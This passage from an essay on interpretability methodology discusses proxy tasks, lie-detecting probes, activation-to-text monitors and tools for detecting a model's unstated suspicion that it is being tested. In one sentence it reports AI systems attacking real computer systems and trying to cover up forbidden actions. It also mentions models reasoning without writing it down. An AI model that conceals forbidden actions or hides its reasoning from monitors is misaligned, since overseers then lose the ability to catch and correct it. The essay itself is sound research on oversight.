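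In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had similarly moved from fully explaining networks towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what the models write may miss problems. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team already monitors models with tools that translate activations into text, but it doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

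The practical standard has a clear advantage over the scores researchers used before. Partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures, so a team could have kept improving those scores without learning anything about the model. Testing autoencoders on a task with known answers, against a simple method they had to beat, would have revealed the problem sooner.

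Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations under which the method would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. Suppose a probe detects 95 per cent of lies in tests where researchers told a model to lie. The probe may be detecting either the lie or the instruction. Both explanations predict the same score, but we have reason to trust the probe on a model that lies without being told to only if it detects the lie. Similarly, being able to control a behaviour does not show how the model produces it. If adding a certain pattern to the activations makes a model refuse more often, engineers can use it to control refusals, but the model may not use that pattern when it refuses by itself.

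A defender of the practical standard can answer that researchers should test the probe on lies nobody asked for. This is a good answer where such lies are available and someone can identify them. But the two sides then largely agree, since the test is useful because it separates the two explanations.

The disagreement is harder to settle when nobody can check the answer, for instance when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool reported this suspicion more often on test conversations than on real ones, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. One would expect these results if the tool worked, but also if it merely responded to the artificial style of the tests.

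Karvonen and colleagues regard their forecasting task as a proxy for cases where nobody can check the answers, since it asks the same kind of question but has answers that researchers can check. They take failure on it as a bad sign for using a tool in those cases. Success would be weaker evidence, because it would carry over only if the hidden causes resembled those that researchers can test by editing a prompt. How faithfully proxy tasks represent the real ones is among the open problems that Barez and colleagues list for the field.
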